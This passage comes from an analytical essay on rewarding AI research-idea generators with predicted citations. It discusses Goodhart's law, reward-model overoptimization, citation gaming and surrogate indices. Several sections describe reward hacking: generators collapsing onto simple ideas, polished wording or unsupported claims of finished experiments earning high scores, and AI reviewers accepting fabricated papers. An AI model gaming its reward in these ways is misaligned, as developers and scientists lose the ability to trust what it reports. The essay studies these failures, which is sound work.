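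Si and colleagues examined whether the cause was the changes that researchers made while carrying out the ideas. The researchers made about three changes per idea, all to details of the experiments, such as the choice of dataset. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. Six others called for human evaluators, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. In one case, reviewers praised the plan to consult native speakers and later criticized its absence. But leaving out all six didn't change the conclusions. A better explanation is that reviewers of a proposal tended to assume the method would work, while reviewers of the finished project could see whether it did.

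The study covers a single kind of research and a model from 2024, and its final scores are still reviewers' opinions, not citations. It also didn't test a generator trained on predicted impact. Such a generator might have learned to propose ideas that work, since methods that fail are probably cited less. But Scientific Judge has no results showing whether an idea works, and neither did the experts who scored the proposals.

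Researchers can't always carry out a conceptual idea. They can find out in a few weeks whether a prompting method improves a benchmark score, but physicists took 37 years to test the EPR argument.

### Training on results instead of forecasts

A later experiment rewarded ideas for their actual results instead of forecasts. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models propose improvements to two training procedures, one for building a small language model and one for teaching a model mathematics. Another language model turned each idea into code, and a computer cluster ran it. The team trained a generator from the same model family as Scientific Thinker, using the same basic algorithm. The reward was the measured performance, or zero if the code failed.

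The average idea improved. On the mathematics task, average accuracy rose from 25.3 to 34.3 percent over 40 rounds, with failures counted as zero. But the best idea in each round did not clearly improve, and Si and colleagues argue that the best idea matters more for discovery.

The generator had learned to favor simple ideas, which were more likely to run. On the other task, it proposed 128 ideas per round. At the start, 51 of them made one of two simple changes, either swapping one standard component for another or averaging saved copies of the model. After 68 rounds, 119 of the 128 did. Complicated ideas failed to run more often and so were more likely to earn zero reward, and the model's written reasoning became shorter as it moved away from them. Si and colleagues briefly tried several remedies, including a penalty for similar ideas, but stopped after seeing no clear early gains.

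The reward in this experiment was a real measurement, so a poor forecast can't explain the loss of variety. A reward based on predicted citations could cause the same loss, in addition to any problems caused by prediction errors. Scientific Thinker trained on 4,000 different seed papers instead of a single task, which should make literal repetition less likely, although one general recipe can still fit many seed papers.

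Si and colleagues also used the results to search for good ideas without retraining the generator. In each round, a model received earlier ideas and their results, then proposed variations on the successful ones along with new ideas. Within ten rounds, the search reached 69.4 percent accuracy on the mathematics task, compared with 48.0 percent for the starting method and 68.8 percent for the best student in a Stanford course. On the other task, it cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. The search used stronger models than the training run, so the two approaches aren't directly comparable. Still, a search can keep one excellent idea and discard the rest, while the training run changed the generator to raise the average result of its ideas.

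### Variety, concepts and later uptake

Neither Tong and colleagues nor Kale and colleagues report whether training made their generators' ideas less varied. Tong and colleagues leave recognizing distinctive and diverse ideas to future work. All three of the trained model's ideas that they print propose a system that adapts something dynamically, but so do two of the three from the untrained model. A proper test would compare many ideas from before and after training. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* similarly compares the distribution of language models' ideas with that of ideas in human papers.

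Neither group measured conceptual content either. Kale and colleagues' design leaves little room for it. Their generator is given a goal, so it can't pose a new problem, and it is told to describe a method from input to output, with components and a training procedure where they apply. A new definition or theory would hardly fit that form. Scientific Thinker's instructions explicitly allow entirely new problems, but all three of its printed ideas are methods for training or running language models.

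Nobody has tracked whether researchers adopt either generator's ideas. Tong and colleagues suggest carrying out some of Scientific Thinker's ideas, which could show within months whether they work. Finding out whether they last will take much longer. The seed papers date from 2025, so even a three-year citation window for the follow-up ideas can't end before 2028.

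## How would a reward for citability go wrong?

Until the trained generators' ideas have a citation record, the best evidence on what a citation reward would do comes from theory and from experience with other imperfect measures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways the link between a measure and a goal can break. Selecting on the measure also selects for noise. Selection can also favor extreme cases where the usual relationship no longer holds. Someone can change a feature that accompanies success but doesn't cause it. And an agent with other goals can game the measure.

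### Selecting for noise

Suppose that an agent proposes 1,000 definitions of deception in language models, and a developer picks the one with the highest predicted citations. Assume that the forecasts correlate at 0.3 with the definitions' true value, and that both follow a normal distribution. In standard deviations from the average, the highest of 1,000 forecasts is typically about 3.2. The winner's expected true value is much lower:

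expected true value = correlation × forecast = 0.3 × 3.24 ≈ 0.97

The winner stands out mostly because its error happened to be very favorable. It is still a good deal better than a random pick, which would average 0. But it has about a one in six chance of being worse than the average definition, and only an 8 percent chance of being among the best 1 percent.

| Ideas to choose from | Winner's forecast | Winner's expected true value |
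|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1.46 |

As the number of candidate definitions grows, the forecast overstates the winner's value by more, but the winner's true value also rises. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because a developer who knows how noisy the measure is can use Bayes' rule to lower the forecast. This correction makes the estimate of the winner's value more realistic but doesn't change which definition wins.

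The result is worse if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x². Among 1,000 ideas, the largest error would be around 32 standard deviations, while the best true value would still be about 3.2. The winner would almost always be an idea with a huge error, and its true value would be close to average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more generally that if the errors are independent of the true value and have much heavier tails, the expected true value of the selected cases falls back to the average as the selection threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They show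 that which form occurs depends on the tail of the error.

Citation counts have heavy tails, and some of the extreme counts are for convenient software rather than great ideas. But the value of ideas may also have a heavy tail. If so, some of the highest scores will belong to exceptional work, and selecting for high scores will sometimes find it.

Errors can also depend on the kind of idea. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 definitions are highly novel but otherwise like the rest, and that the forecast scores them one standard deviation too low because such work gains its citations late. Theчance that a novel definition is chosen would fall from 10 percent to about 0.3 percent. The same bias does less damage when there are fewer definitions to choose from. Among ten definitions, one of them novel, the novel one would still be chosen 1.5 percent of the time.

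### Extremes, mistaken causes and gaming

A model that forecasts citations can also fail when an agent's ideas are unlike the papers the model was trained on. Among published papers, a definition of deception that covers more kinds of systems probably draws more citations, because more researchers can use it. An agent rewarded for predicted citations might keep broadening its definition until it covers a thermostat with a faulty sensor. Such a definition is useless because it excludes almost nothing. Its predicted citations could still be rising, since the model's training data contained no definitions that broad.

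A reward for citability could also favor features that accompany good research but don't cause it. Papers with long reference lists tend to be cited more, perhaps because authors who know their field well both cite more work and do better research. An agent writing up an experiment on antibiotic resistance could raise the paper's citation forecast by adding 40 references, without changing the experiment. Stegehuis and colleagues left the number of references out of their forecast to prevent this. Leaving out a feature is easy in a formula with two inputs, but a language model that reads an abstract may rely on thousands of such features, and its developer can't list them all.

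Gaming requires an agent that pursues the reward instead of what the developer wanted. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Suppose a research agent proves a theorem in graph theory with three consequences. It could present everything in one paper, or it could split the same mathematics into four papers that each cite all the earlier ones, which would produce six citations.

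If the reward is a forecast, the agent only has to produce text that scores well and doesn't need to publish. *TIGER*, whose generator learns from researchers' ratings, lists polished wording, repackaged literature and unsupported claims of finished experiments as ways to earn a high reward without a better idea. As a safeguard, another model rewrites each idea in neutral language before the reward model scores it, and a separate judge subtracts points for faults such as presenting expected results as established. This should stop the tricks its designers anticipated, but the judge is also a language model, and the generator could learn to exploit its mistakes.

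### Over-optimizing a learned reward

Before anyone trained a generator on predicted citations, researchers had measured how learned rewards fail. The classic experiment is in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model, called the gold model, in place of human judgment. They used it to compare pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on the results, and then optimized language models to score well with the smaller ones. The language models' scores from the gold model rose at first, then fell while their scores from the smaller models kept rising.

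When the optimization consisted of picking the best of n answers, the gold score followed

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from those of the starting model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem.

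Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because with them the true value keeps rising, as in the table of 1,000 definitions. Either the errors had a different distribution or another of the four mechanisms was involved. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports the same kind of turning point across a wide range of simulated environments and reward functions, so the pattern isn't unique to language models.

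Newer work clarifies how much more data would help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence. They then varied M from 600 to 300,000, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, and this form fitted the best gold scores well. For their smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. Either way, returns diminish quickly. Scientific Judge has already learned from more than 700,000 pairs. If data is the limiting factor, ten times as many would raise the achievable gain by about 8 percent.

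Even that is optimistic for a citation reward, because in these experiments the labels came from the same gold model that defined success. Citation labels only record citations, so more of them would improve forecasts of citations but not necessarily judgments of worth.

### Ensembles and penalties for drift

A common defense is to average several reward models, so that an answer can't win by exploiting the quirks of one. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that averaging reduces over-optimization, especially if the models differ from the beginning of their training and not just in the final stage. But it didn't eliminate the problem, because some errors were common to every model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why averaging helps, and Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward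 Hacking*, give one of where it stops helping. If J judges make errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

σ² × [1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J]

With five judges and a correlation of 0.6, this is 0.68σ². A million judges would only bring it down to 0.6σ².

Judges trained on the same citation records would probably share many errors. For example, they would all underrate ideas that are recognized late. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Detecting such an error requires an outside measure of quality or extra assumptions about how the errors arise.

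The other common defense is a penalty on KL divergence, which discourages the model from drifting far from its starting version. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. At any distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without it, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A model can then earn an arbitrarily high reward by occasionally producing an extreme output, with almost no drift and no real improvement.

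The two reward models they tested appeared to have light tails. An upper limit on the reward also prevents this failure. The rewards for Scientific Thinker and for Kale and colleagues' generator both have one, so neither generator should fail this way. But the limit also means that an idea that transforms a field can earn no more than one that is merely popular.

The penalty can also do harm. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a stronger penalty cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821 because it pulled the model back toward the mixture of answers it gave before training. Keeping an idea generator close to its starting model would limit gaming, but it would probably limit originality too.

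### Citation incentives among human researchers

Universities have already tried something like a citation reward on people, and Italy went further than most. Under a reform that began in 2010, anyone who wants a professorship there must first obtain a national accreditation. In the natural sciences and engineering, candidates had to pass thresholds on at least two of three indicators: journal articles, citations, and the h-index, which is the largest number h such that h of a researcher's papers have at least h citations each. Self-citations counted, and each threshold was at first the median among professors who already held the position.

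Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, followed more than 15,000 Italian professors. After the accreditation began, self-citation rates rose by 9.5 percent on average, adjusting for the number of papers, coauthors and degree of specialization. Individuals varied a great deal, but very few were outliers.

Self-citation rates can't reveal citation clubs, whose members cite each other instead of themselves. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, therefore measured the share of each country's citations that came from the same country. Italy's share was 20.62 percent in 2000. By 2016 it was the highest in the G10, a group of eleven rich countries. International collaboration tends to raise this share, because a paper by Italian and French authors counts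 as domestic in both countries. But Italy collaborated least in the group, so collaboration can't be the reason. *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019* also finds that Italy is the only G10 country with an anomalous trend, which begins in 2010.

*The false myth of the rise in self-citations* (2019) disputes the rise and credits the evaluations with increasing the impact of Italian research. National figures can't separate strategic citations from ordinary ones, so Baccini and colleagues rely on the timing and on a comparison with other countries. Abramo and colleagues have no such comparison in their main result, but they have data on individuals. The two approaches make up for each other's weaknesses, and together they make a fairly strong case that the rules changed how Italian researchers cite. The rules could also have improved Italian research.

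An increase of 9.5 percent is modest, but professors care about things other than accreditation, and colleagues notice when someone cites themselves too much. A training run adjusts a model hundreds of times based only on the score, so an agent could adapt to the reward much more completely.

Self-citation is also the easiest response to measure. Baccini and colleagues describe a concern that researchers avoid unconventional and interdisciplinary topics because these score poorly, though they say evidence on such effects was mostly anecdotal until recently. Avoiding these topics would be a more serious problem than self-citation for a reward meant to produce new concepts.

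### AI tools and the range of topics

Research that uses AI suggests how scientists can succeed individually while their field narrows. Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences for *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which *Nature* accepted in late 2025. A language model identified 310,957 of the papers as using AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations.

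Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by converting each paper's text into a point in a space where similar papers lie close together, then comparing the diameters of equally sized batches of papers. Batches of AI papers had a diameter 4.63 percent smaller than batches of other papers, and the narrowing appeared in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite each other. Hao and colleagues call the result "lonely crowds", in which many researchers focus on the same popular work without building on one another's.

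The follow-up work to a single AI paper covered slightly more ground than the follow-up work to other papers. So the narrowing comes from overlap between papers, not from individual papers being dull. A reward that scores each idea separately would not account for that overlap. If 500 agents each propose a promising variation on the same method, every proposal may deserve its score, but the field gets little from the last 400.

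Nobody rewarded these scientists for predicted citations, and the study can't show that AI caused the narrowing. It also leaves out computer science and mathematics, and most of its data predate large language models. Hao and colleagues found that where researchers used AI was strongly related to the availability of data and almost unrelated to a topic's earlier impact or funding.

If data availability is the reason, AI should broaden research when it provides data on neglected subjects. That seems to have happened with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins without a known structure rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to proteins that already had one. They found no such shift in early drug development. AI therefore does not inevitably narrow research, and whether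 it does probably depends on what the system makes easy or rewarding.

### Agents that write, review and cite

So far, citations have mostly come from human readers, which gives them some independence from the systems that train on them. That independence weakens as agents take over more of the writing and reviewing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, model how authors and reviewers might adapt to each other. Authors choose between exploratory research and research designed to get accepted. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and quick assessment based on superficial signs. Let x be the share of authors who aim for acceptance and y the share of assessments that are quick. Then

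authors' advantage from aiming for acceptance = α + β × y

reviewers' advantage from quick assessment = γ + κ × x

Quick assessment makes aiming for acceptance more rewarding, so β is positive. Low-effort papers aimed at acceptance increase the workload, which makes quick assessment more attractive, so κ is also positive. Whichever choice is more rewarding becomes more common.

With invented values of α = −0.3, β = 0.5, γ = −0.2 and κ = 0.4, authors prefer to aim for acceptance once more than 60 percent of assessments are quick, and reviewers prefer quick assessment once more than half of authors aim for acceptance. Exploration and careful review win out if both shares start below these thresholds, and disappear if both start above them. Once they have disappeared, small changes can't bring them back, because authors are still better off aiming for acceptance if quick assessments fall from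 100 to 70 percent. Audits and rewards for careful reviewing can reverse the process, and even temporary support has a lasting effect if it pushes the community past the boundary between the two outcomes.

The model is a warning rather than a forecast, and it concerns acceptance, not citations. But Liu and colleagues cite evidence that appearances can fool AI reviewers. In one adversarial test, AI reviewers accepted up to 82 percent of the papers that agents had fabricated without running any experiments. Some reviewers noted doubts about the papers' integrity and still gave them passing scores. In a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, human evaluators tended to select proposals that people had rated as more novel, while GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did not.

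Citations could create a similar loop. Developers train a predictor on citation records, and agents learn which topics to pursue from its predictions. The agents then choose which papers to cite in their own work, and those citations enter the records used to train the next predictor.

Suppose two topics are equally good and human authors divide their citations evenly between them. A predictor slightly favors one. Agents then set that topic's share of their references 20 percentage points above its share in the latest records, up to 100 percent. The favored topic's share of all citations would change as follows.

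| Share of references chosen by agents | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 50% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 70% |
| Four fifths | 50% | 66% | 79% | 89% | 90% |

Human opinion never changes in this example. Each new predictor would also seem accurate, because it correctly forecasts citations that agents trained on earlier predictors are about to make. A test on recent papers, like those in the 2026 studies of citation prediction, would not expose the problem.

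Filtering out suspicious citations is hard. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (Alam, 2026) presents a tool that can exclude citations from within a researcher's circle of coauthors and colleagues. Such a filter could miss the connection between two agents built on the same language model, which may have no coauthor or institution in common yet favor the same papers for the same reasons. Alam also warns against using the tool's scores for hiring, promotion or funding, because they describe where citations come from, not how good the work is.

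### Light use of an imperfect forecast

Even a mediocre citation forecast could improve on present practice. In the experiment by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, experts' scores for human-written proposals correlated at only 0.16 with reviewers' scores for the finished projects. At that correlation, picking the highest-scored of ten ideas gains about 0.25 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.46 at a correlation of 0.3. If a citation forecast correlated with worth at 0.3, a funder could get better research by using it to choose which proposals deserve a closer look.

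This argument is sound for light optimization. When a developer picks from ten ordinary ideas, all of them resemble the papers the forecast was based on, and whoever wrote them has had no practice at gaming it. *Embedded Agency* makes the same point, that typical outputs avoid the failures that occur at extremes. With more optimization, the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments also rose before they fell. The argument is weaker if the forecast has heavy-tailed errors or undervalues the kind of work the developer wants. In the example with a penalty on novel definitions, even choosing among ten ideas excluded nearly all of them.

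It also matters how often someone checks the work itself. In the model of *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, noisy scores alone correlate with true value at about 0.7. If a share q of papers gets a thorough check that reveals their true value, the correlation rises to

1 / √(1 + (1 − q)²)

This is 0.71 with no checks, 0.89 if half the papers are checked, and 1 if all are. Authors also gain more from improving appearances as checks become rarer, and below some level of checking they do best to put no effort into real quality. The past correlation between scores and value can still look strong when that happens, so a good record on human papers doesn't guarantee that the score will work once agents have begun to respond to it.

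Some kinds of research can be checked more thoroughly. According to Liu and colleagues, an audit of AI research systems identified methodological flaws with 53.7 percent accuracy from the manuscript alone and 81.5 percent when the auditor could also inspect records of the work. But such an audit checks only whether the research is sound, and nobody can tell by inspecting a new definition or theory whether it will matter in thirty years.

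A developer who trains an agent on predicted citations would find it hard to know when to stop optimizing. Gao and colleagues could find the point at which more optimization did harm because they could check the gold model at every step. The developer has no such measure of lasting worth. Predicted citations would keep rising after the ideas had started to get worse, and evidence of the decline might take decades to appear.

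## Which rewards could allow for delay without waiting decades?

A training run can't wait decades for citations, so a reward that allows for delay has to use information that exists today. The most direct approach is to learn from older papers, such as those from 1930 or 1990, which already have their late citations.

### Models trained only on old text

Old papers give a fair test of a forecast only if the model's training data doesn't reveal their later success. Telling a current model to ignore everything after 1935 isn't enough. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is connected to the question only through cause and effect. Several groups have instead trained models from scratch on old text.

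*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained the smaller TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on old Polish text, lists others, including Ranke-4B and ChronoGPT. The date on which a model's training text ends limits how long a citation window a fair test can use.

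| Model | Training text ends | Longest citation window by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 113 years |
| talkie | 1930 | 96 years |
| Ranke-4B, several versions | 1913 to 1946 | 80 to 113 years |
| ChronoGPT, one version a year | 1999 to 2024 | 2 to 27 years |

A developer could run a fair test on talkie using the EPR paper, because the model's training text ends more than four years before the paper appeared. The developer would show talkie several physics papers from 1935, including EPR, and ask which would draw the most citations over the next 90 years. Levine and colleagues suggest a related test of whether such a model can arrive at later discoveries on its own, but they report no results.

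Later facts can still leak into the training text through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. Talkie correctly names Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and has some information about the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editorial notes, and taught their model to answer questions using almost only words from old source passages, but they still find it hard to eliminate every leak.

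Citation labels can also leak information about the future. Suppose a developer trains the 1999 version of ChronoGPT to forecast citations, using papers from 1990 and their citation counts up to 2026. Those counts reflect which topics became popular after 1999, and the model could use that information to judge papers from 2000. To prevent this, the developer would have to count only citations made by the end of 1999. With a 27-year citation window, the training papers would then have to be from 1972 or earlier.

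Old-text models are also weak. On a set of easy school science questions, TypewriterLM scores 43.3 percent and talkie 55.8 percent, while a modern model with 4 billion parameters scores 77.4 percent. Scanning errors are one reason. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and that simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Scientific text is scarce too. The Royal Society's papers, TypewriterLM's only dedicated scientific collection, make up 0.13 percent of its training text.

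*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the forecasts of such models as a conservative lower bound on what is predictable. If talkie picked out the EPR paper, and leaks could be ruled out, this would be strong evidence that a reader can recognize some delayed work in advance. If it failed, the model might simply not be good enough at physics.

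A developer couldn't use talkie itself to reward a modern agent, because a model with a 1930 cutoff can't judge an idea about language models. But if a method of training forecasters worked for cutoffs in 1999, 2000 and 2001, the developer would have some reason to trust the same method with a current model. The resulting reward would still be open to over-optimization, like any learned reward.

### Labels that favor late citations

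A developer can also change what the label counts as success, for example by ignoring a paper's first ten years of citations or by counting citations from other fields twice. Some evidence supports giving other fields extra weight, since the highly novel papers that Wang, Veugelers and Stephan studied had a clear citation advantage in other fields but none in their own.

Such labels stop a reward model from treating a known sleeping beauty as a failure. They help much less with new ideas, because forecasters can't predict which ones will awaken. Suppose 1 in 800 neglected papers awakens and then draws 400 citations. A forecaster that can't identify that paper in advance should add 400/800, or half a citation, to the forecast for each. Counting late citations twice raises that to only one citation, so the reward for proposing delayed work hardly changes, even though the label is now fair to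 it.

The new labels would also give agents new ways to score well. A label based on late citations would favor software and laboratory methods over concepts even more than the old labels do. A reward for citations from other fields could lead an agent to attach a medical application and an economic one to every idea, whether or not they make sense.

### The surrogate index

Economists have a similar problem when they want to know whether a training program will raise people's earnings ten years later. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early outcomes, which they call surrogates, into one estimate of the late outcome.

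The method needs two sets of data. In older data, both the surrogates S and the late outcome Y are known, along with background characteristics X. From these, one estimates the average late outcome for each combination:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The newer data come from an experiment in which only the early outcomes are known so far. One computes the index for everyone in it and compares the two groups:

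estimated long-term effect = average index with the treatment − average index without it

Athey and colleagues tested this on a job training experiment at four sites in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and used the other three to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments relate to later employment. Six quarters of early data gave an estimate close to the true effect over nine years, with standard errors 35 percent smaller.

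For research agents, the treatment could be a new training method. A developer would randomly assign research problems to an old and a new agent, publish the resulting ideas, and collect early outcomes for two years. Suppose that, in older papers, each early citation from the paper's own field is associated with two later citations, and each early citation from another field with six. If the new agent's ideas average three more early citations from their own field than the old agent's, and one fewer from other fields, the index changes by 3 × 2 − 1 × 6 = 0. A simple count of early citations would show a gain of two per idea.

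A two-year wait is short enough for choosing between training methods, but far too long for rewarding each training step. The index is also designed to estimate an average effect over many cases, so it is less suited to grading a single idea.

The method requires a fair comparison between the groups and two further assumptions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that the choice of agent affects an idea's late citations only through the early outcomes, so once those outcomes are known, knowing which agent produced the idea gives no further information about its late citations. Comparability means that the relation between early and late outcomes in the old data still holds in the new data. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes both as forms of invariance, because the same relation must hold for treated and untreated groups (surrogacy) and for past and present experiments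 (comparability).

Surrogacy fails when papers differ in novelty. Highly novel papers tend to gain their citations late, so a highly novel paper and an ordinary one with equal citations after two years will probably have different totals later. If the new agent's ideas are more novel, the index will underrate them. Adding a measure of novelty to the surrogates could partly correct this, but it wouldn't help much with a paper like EPR's, whose later success depended on a theorem and experiments that didn't yet exist.

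An agent that optimizes the early outcome breaks comparability. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that uses clicks on an advertisement to predict purchases. This works when the advertisements are informative, but clickbait raises clicks without making anyone want the product. The late outcome can even get worse while the early one improves. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls this the surrogate paradox and gives the example of users who are more active at first but less likely to stay.

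Athey and colleagues suggest adding time spent on the website as a surrogate, because an advertisement that attracts only clicks would then score lower. Using more surrogates would also make a research reward harder to game, but an agent could still learn to raise each one, for example by writing papers that are easy to cite and releasing code that is easy to reuse.

Nobody can test the assumptions until the late outcomes arrive. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions together have no testable implications in the data the method uses. They propose building a public library of indices that have worked in past studies. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) cautions that accuracy in one study doesn't guarantee accuracy in the next. This is a particular concern for AI because each new agent is a new treatment.

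### Paying once the outcome is known

People sometimes receive their reward decades after the work. John Clauser, Alain Aspect and Anton Zeilinger shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics for experiments that began with Clauser's in 1972. A distant prize can still motivate researchers because they can imagine winning it. A training algorithm only uses rewards it has already received, so a prize paid in 2050 can't change a model trained in 2026. The prospect of that prize could influence the company that trains the model, if the company expects to still exist in 2050 to receive it.

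Crediting the model itself is difficult because the developer will have replaced it long before. (Bell had the same problem. He died in 1990, and the Nobel Prize doesn't go to the dead.) The developer could instead use the old model's successful ideas to train its successor. But reinforcement learning normally uses the current model's own attempts. To use another model's attempt, one can multiply its effect on training by a correction:

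weight = probability that the new model writes this text / probability that the old model does

Even small differences between the old and new models make this weight unstable. For an idea of 400 tokens, if the new model gives each token a probability 1 percent higher than the old model did, the weight is 1.01^400, or about 54. If each probability is 1 percent lower, the weight is about 0.02. Models built decades apart would differ far more. *TIGER*, which trains a generator on researchers' ratings, caps a similar weight at 2.

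A new model would also learn little from an old idea that succeeded, because by 2050 the idea would be in the textbooks it was trained on. It would be more useful to learn which features of ideas from 2026 correlated with later success. To do this, a developer could record every idea an agent proposes, including those nobody pursues, and update the reward model with outcomes after three, ten and thirty years. The record would be free of hindsight and would include failures that never reached a journal.

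Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, has begun a record of this kind. On 17 August 2026, Mao froze 200 research questions from four generators, to be scored on the literature of 2027 to 2030. Until then, the evidence comes from tests on past literature, in which several systems generated astronomy questions from papers published before a cutoff date. Mao then used later papers to judge whether researchers had answered each question, made progress on it, asked it themselves or ignored it. In a first trial, one question challenged a published claim that a planet outside the solar system has very little water. Three later analyses refuted the claim.

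In a larger trial, later papers took up 96 percent of the questions a language model wrote directly. But they also took up 73 percent of questions made from random templates, so a question can draw attention just by being about a popular topic. Only 15 percent of the language model's questions had been answered, compared with 39 percent of those built from patterns in the published evidence. Broad questions would therefore easily earn a reward for attention, while a reward for answers could favor easy questions. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) takes a similar approach with a five-year window.

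People may disagree about an outcome even after it is known. Two people who independently classified 90 items agreed at only 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leading language models agreed with each other at 0.60, which would have made the scoring look far more reliable than it was. Mao also acknowledges that an excellent question can go unanswered "for want of an instrument", and a window of a few years will often end before anyone builds one.

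### Rewarding a set of ideas

Most of the rewards discussed so far score ideas one at a time, so they favor ideas that are likely to do fairly well. A developer who needs only one great idea could instead reward an agent for the best idea in a set. Suppose an agent proposes ten ideas. A safe idea is always worth 10. A long shot has a 2 percent chance of being worth 200 and is otherwise worth nothing, so it is worth 4 on average.

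| Ten ideas | Average value per idea | Expected value of the best idea |
|---|---|---|
| Ten safe ideas | 10 | 10 |
| Ten independent long shots | 4 | 36.6 |
| One safe idea and nine independent long shots | 4.6 | 41.6 |
| One safe idea and nine versions of the same long shot | 4.6 | 13.8 |

Rewarding an agent for its best idea, rather than for the average of its ideas, favors one safe idea and nine long shots over ten safe ideas. Most of the advantage disappears if the nine long shots all succeed or fail together.

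But these figures assume someone eventually finds out which idea was worth 200. During training, the developer has only forecasts. If the reward model predicts each idea's average value, it gives every long shot a 4 and every safe idea a 10. The highest forecast in the set is then 10 for both the best mixture and the ten safe ideas, so the agent gains nothing by taking risks. To reward long shots, the model would have to forecast the whole range of outcomes, including how likely an idea is to be worth 200. The citation forecast by Stegehuis and colleagues does give a range, but early signals are least informative about the upper end of that range.

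Dividing the credit among the ideas is also tricky. One method rewards each idea for how much the set would lose without it. In the third row of the table, the safe idea earns 8.3 and each long shot about 3.2. In the fourth row, each version of the long shot earns nothing, because removing one leaves eight others. That discourages duplicates, but it gives no credit to the one version worth keeping. Crediting ideas in order, each for what it adds to the ones before it, avoids this. If the safe idea comes first, the first version of the long shot earns 3.8 and the other eight earn nothing.

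A developer could also reward variety directly, by giving a bonus to ideas that are far apart in meaning. Comparing texts is quick and takes little computation, but two descriptions can look different while depending on the same assumption. An agent could earn the bonus by changing its vocabulary, or by adding strange ideas with no chance of success. Si, Yang and colleagues tried a similarity penalty and got disappointing results, but they stopped early, so their trial is only weak evidence against the approach.

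### Checks that are available now

Proof checkers and experiments can give a reward within minutes or hours. They don't forecast anything, so delayed recognition can't bias them directly. But they only reward what someone can check today.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* gives a simple rule for how much checking is possible:

share of claims checked = checking capacity / (number of claims × cost of a decisive check)

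The share of claims a team can check decisively is the hours it has divided by the hours needed to check every claim, up to a maximum of 1. The time needed per claim is the length of one check divided by how conclusive it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. If agents make 1,000 claims a week and a check takes five hours with a conclusiveness of 0.8, each claim needs 6.25 hours. A team with 2,500 hours a week can then check 40 percent of the claims, or 20 percent if the agents double their output. A quick simulation may not increase the share, because the time needed per claim rises again if the simulation settles little.

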